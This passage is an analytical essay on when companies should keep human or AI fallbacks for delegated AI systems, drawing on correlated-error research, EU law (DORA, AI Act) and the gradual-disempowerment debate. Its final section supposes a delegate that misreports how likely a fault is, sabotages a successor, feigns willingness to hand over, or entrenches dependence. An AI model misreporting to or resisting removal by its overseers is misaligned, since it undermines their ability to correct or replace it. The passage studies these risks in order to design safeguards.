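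Still, the figure shows how a shared fault would change the illustration. If the fallback repeats the suspected fault 84% of the time, switching to it costs 1,800 but removes only 16% of the risk. Switching then beats keeping the delegate only if the fault is more than 56% likely to be real. At that point, the company would do better to stop the work altogether, which costs 6,000 and removes all the risk, so the fallback would never be worth using against this fault. An earlier model is more useful if a recent update introduced the fault.

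Choosing a fallback model from a different supplier helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Having the same developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Much of the agreement therefore remained even when models shared neither. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

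Keeping several models in reserve does not ensure fallback capacity, because they can make the same mistakes as the model they replace. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not reliably select it.

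A company can at least look for a fallback whose mistakes differ from the delegate's. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, their texts share patterns. They adjusted this measure for character frequency and tested whether it predicted shared errors on ten unrelated question sets. Pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much correlated failure beyond chance as pairs with the most. Comparing the answers by meaning did not separate the pairs in this way.

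The method needs only the models' outputs, so a company could use it without knowing how a supplier built its system. But the relationship was modest, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. Most of the questions also had a single right answer, unlike much of a delegate's work. Testing both systems on the company's own past decisions would be more direct.

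### What European law requires

The European Union already requires financial firms to have something close to a fallback. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and investment firms, among others, according to *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 28 of DORA requires these firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming what they provide to clients. They must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

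DORA covers several of the seven elements. Contracts must let the firm leave in certain cases, including after a serious breach or a material change that could affect the service. They must also provide for the return of the firm's data and a transition period in which the supplier keeps working. Before signing, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one.

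These provisions work better for a supplier that is failing commercially than for a delegate that the firm no longer trusts. A transition period helps if the supplier is going bankrupt, but it keeps a suspect AI system at work for longer. The check for connected suppliers concerns ties between companies, but models from unconnected companies can still make the same mistakes. Article 28 does not cover a system that a bank builds and runs itself. It requires testing but does not specify a live switchover or require firms to keep their staff practised at the delegate's work.

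The EU's AI Act deals mainly with stopping AI systems. *Article 14* requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can ignore or reverse their output, or halt them "in a safe state". It does not require anyone to be able to do the work afterwards. *Article 15* lets makers achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. In *Recital 75*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, "fail-safe plans" are ways of safely interrupting a system.

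Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The manufacturer's purchasing system would probably not count as high-risk.

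If a bank uses an outside supplier's AI system to decide on loans, DORA already requires the bank to prepare a replacement, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require the supplier to provide a way to stop the system. An employer that uses similar software to choose staff will also get a way to stop it, but will have no comparable duty to prepare a replacement.

### When the delegate improves faster than the fallback

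A fallback that is adequate today may not be in five years. If the delegate's output doubles to 200 a day while the fallback still produces 70, revocation loses 7,800 in output and the threshold rises to 39%, higher than the original threshold with no fallback. To keep the threshold at 9%, the fallback would have to produce 170 a day.

A human fallback may also get worse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because institutions would gradually stop depending on human work. In one mechanism they describe, companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The skill then becomes scarce, which makes switching to AI more necessary. A company that stops investing in this way could lose its human fallback before it delegates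 the work.

If rival suppliers' models stay close in ability, an AI fallback can keep up with the delegate as both improve. But the evidence on shared errors suggests that better models also fail in more similar ways. A company may therefore have to choose between another AI system that may share the delegate's fault and people who make different mistakes but fall further behind AI each year.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people can deal with such problems as they emerge, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to help. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably shares people's aims, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

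The second argument is compatible with keeping a fallback. A company that can recover easily from a bad delegate can risk delegating more, and sooner. The first argument is weaker, because people can deal with a problem later only if they have kept the means to do so, and by then the experienced staff may have left.

A company can limit the gap by delegating only as much as its fallback could take over at a tolerable loss. It would give up some of what the delegate could produce.

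### When competitors skip the cost

In the illustration, standby uses 5% of the delegate's output, which is half the company's profit if that profit is 10 a day. A competitor without a fallback can charge less, and if its delegate works well for several years, it may drive the careful company out of business. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to be strong. They describe limits on AI as mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around the limits when the forgone uses are more valuable.

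A fallback can still be profitable under competition if suspicions or outages are frequent enough that companies without one lose more than they save. Competition discourages fallbacks most when serious faults are rare, or when other people bear most of the damage. Suppose the fault would cost outsiders 80,000 on top of the company's own loss of 20,000. At a 20% probability of a fault, a company that has no fallback and counts only its own loss keeps the delegate, at a total expected cost of 20,000. With a fallback, it revokes the delegate's authority at a cost of 1,800. This saves 18,200 in total, enough to pay for about ten years of standby, but only 2,200 of that goes to the company.

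This is a reason for a rule that applies to all competitors. DORA requires financial firms across the EU to have exit plans, so none can lawfully gain an advantage over the others by skipping them, though a competitor outside the EU still might. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition may not be that hard to control, because only a few companies and states lead in AI and governments can regulate companies. This argument is more convincing for the companies that develop AI than for the thousands that will use it. A government can require companies that use AI in its country to keep fallbacks, but checking whether each fallback works is much harder than checking whether a plan exists.

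Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios treat the public as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence, but Jedlička argues that they neglect the resistance it would provoke. Unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Such rules could keep people practised in the work even where employers would not pay for that practice. Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging, since the English workers who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 had little lasting effect.

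Resistance can also come from people who depend on the AI system. Jedlička expects workers and businesses that earn their living from AI to form a bloc that defends it. He notes that technologies are often hard to abandon, even when better ones exist, because people have built routines around them and already spent money on them. Regular switchovers could weaken those routines inside a company, but they would not change the interests of people whose income depends on the delegate.

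### When the delegate influences the decision

The manager in the illustration has to estimate how likely the fault is, and much of the evidence may come from the delegate. If the true probability is 12% but the delegate's reports make it look like 8%, the manager will keep the delegate and leave the fallback unused, because 8% is below the 9% threshold. This can happen even if the delegate isn't trying to deceive anyone, since a system that has misunderstood its task will report that all is well.

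People also tend to trust automated output too much, which researchers call automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A manager who handles 300 recommendations a day may know about automation bias and still approve nearly all of them.

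Some AI safety researchers are trying to build "corrigible" systems, which would not resist or mislead people who try to change them, replace them or switch them off. One proposal is to make the system indifferent to whether it continues, which resembles Shleifer and Vishny's suggestion of generous severance pay for managers. An indifferent delegate would have no reason to sabotage its successor, but also none to keep the fallback in working order. It could also make the company dependent on it simply by doing the work well. Corrigibility would make a fallback safer to use, but the company would still need to have one.

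An AI delegate's willingness to give up authority is also hard to verify. A delegate may hand over smoothly in a quarterly switchover because it expects to resume work afterward. The exercise would still expose clumsy resistance or missing records, but it is weaker evidence of how a capable system would respond to permanent removal.

The company can reduce the delegate's influence by basing the trigger for a handover on evidence from other sources, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and stock counts by warehouse staff. It can also make the delegate's authority expire every three months unless a manager renews it, so that the fallback takes over if managers are in doubt or delay. But managers who have renewed the authority many times may start to do it automatically, particularly if they ask the delegate to prepare the review.
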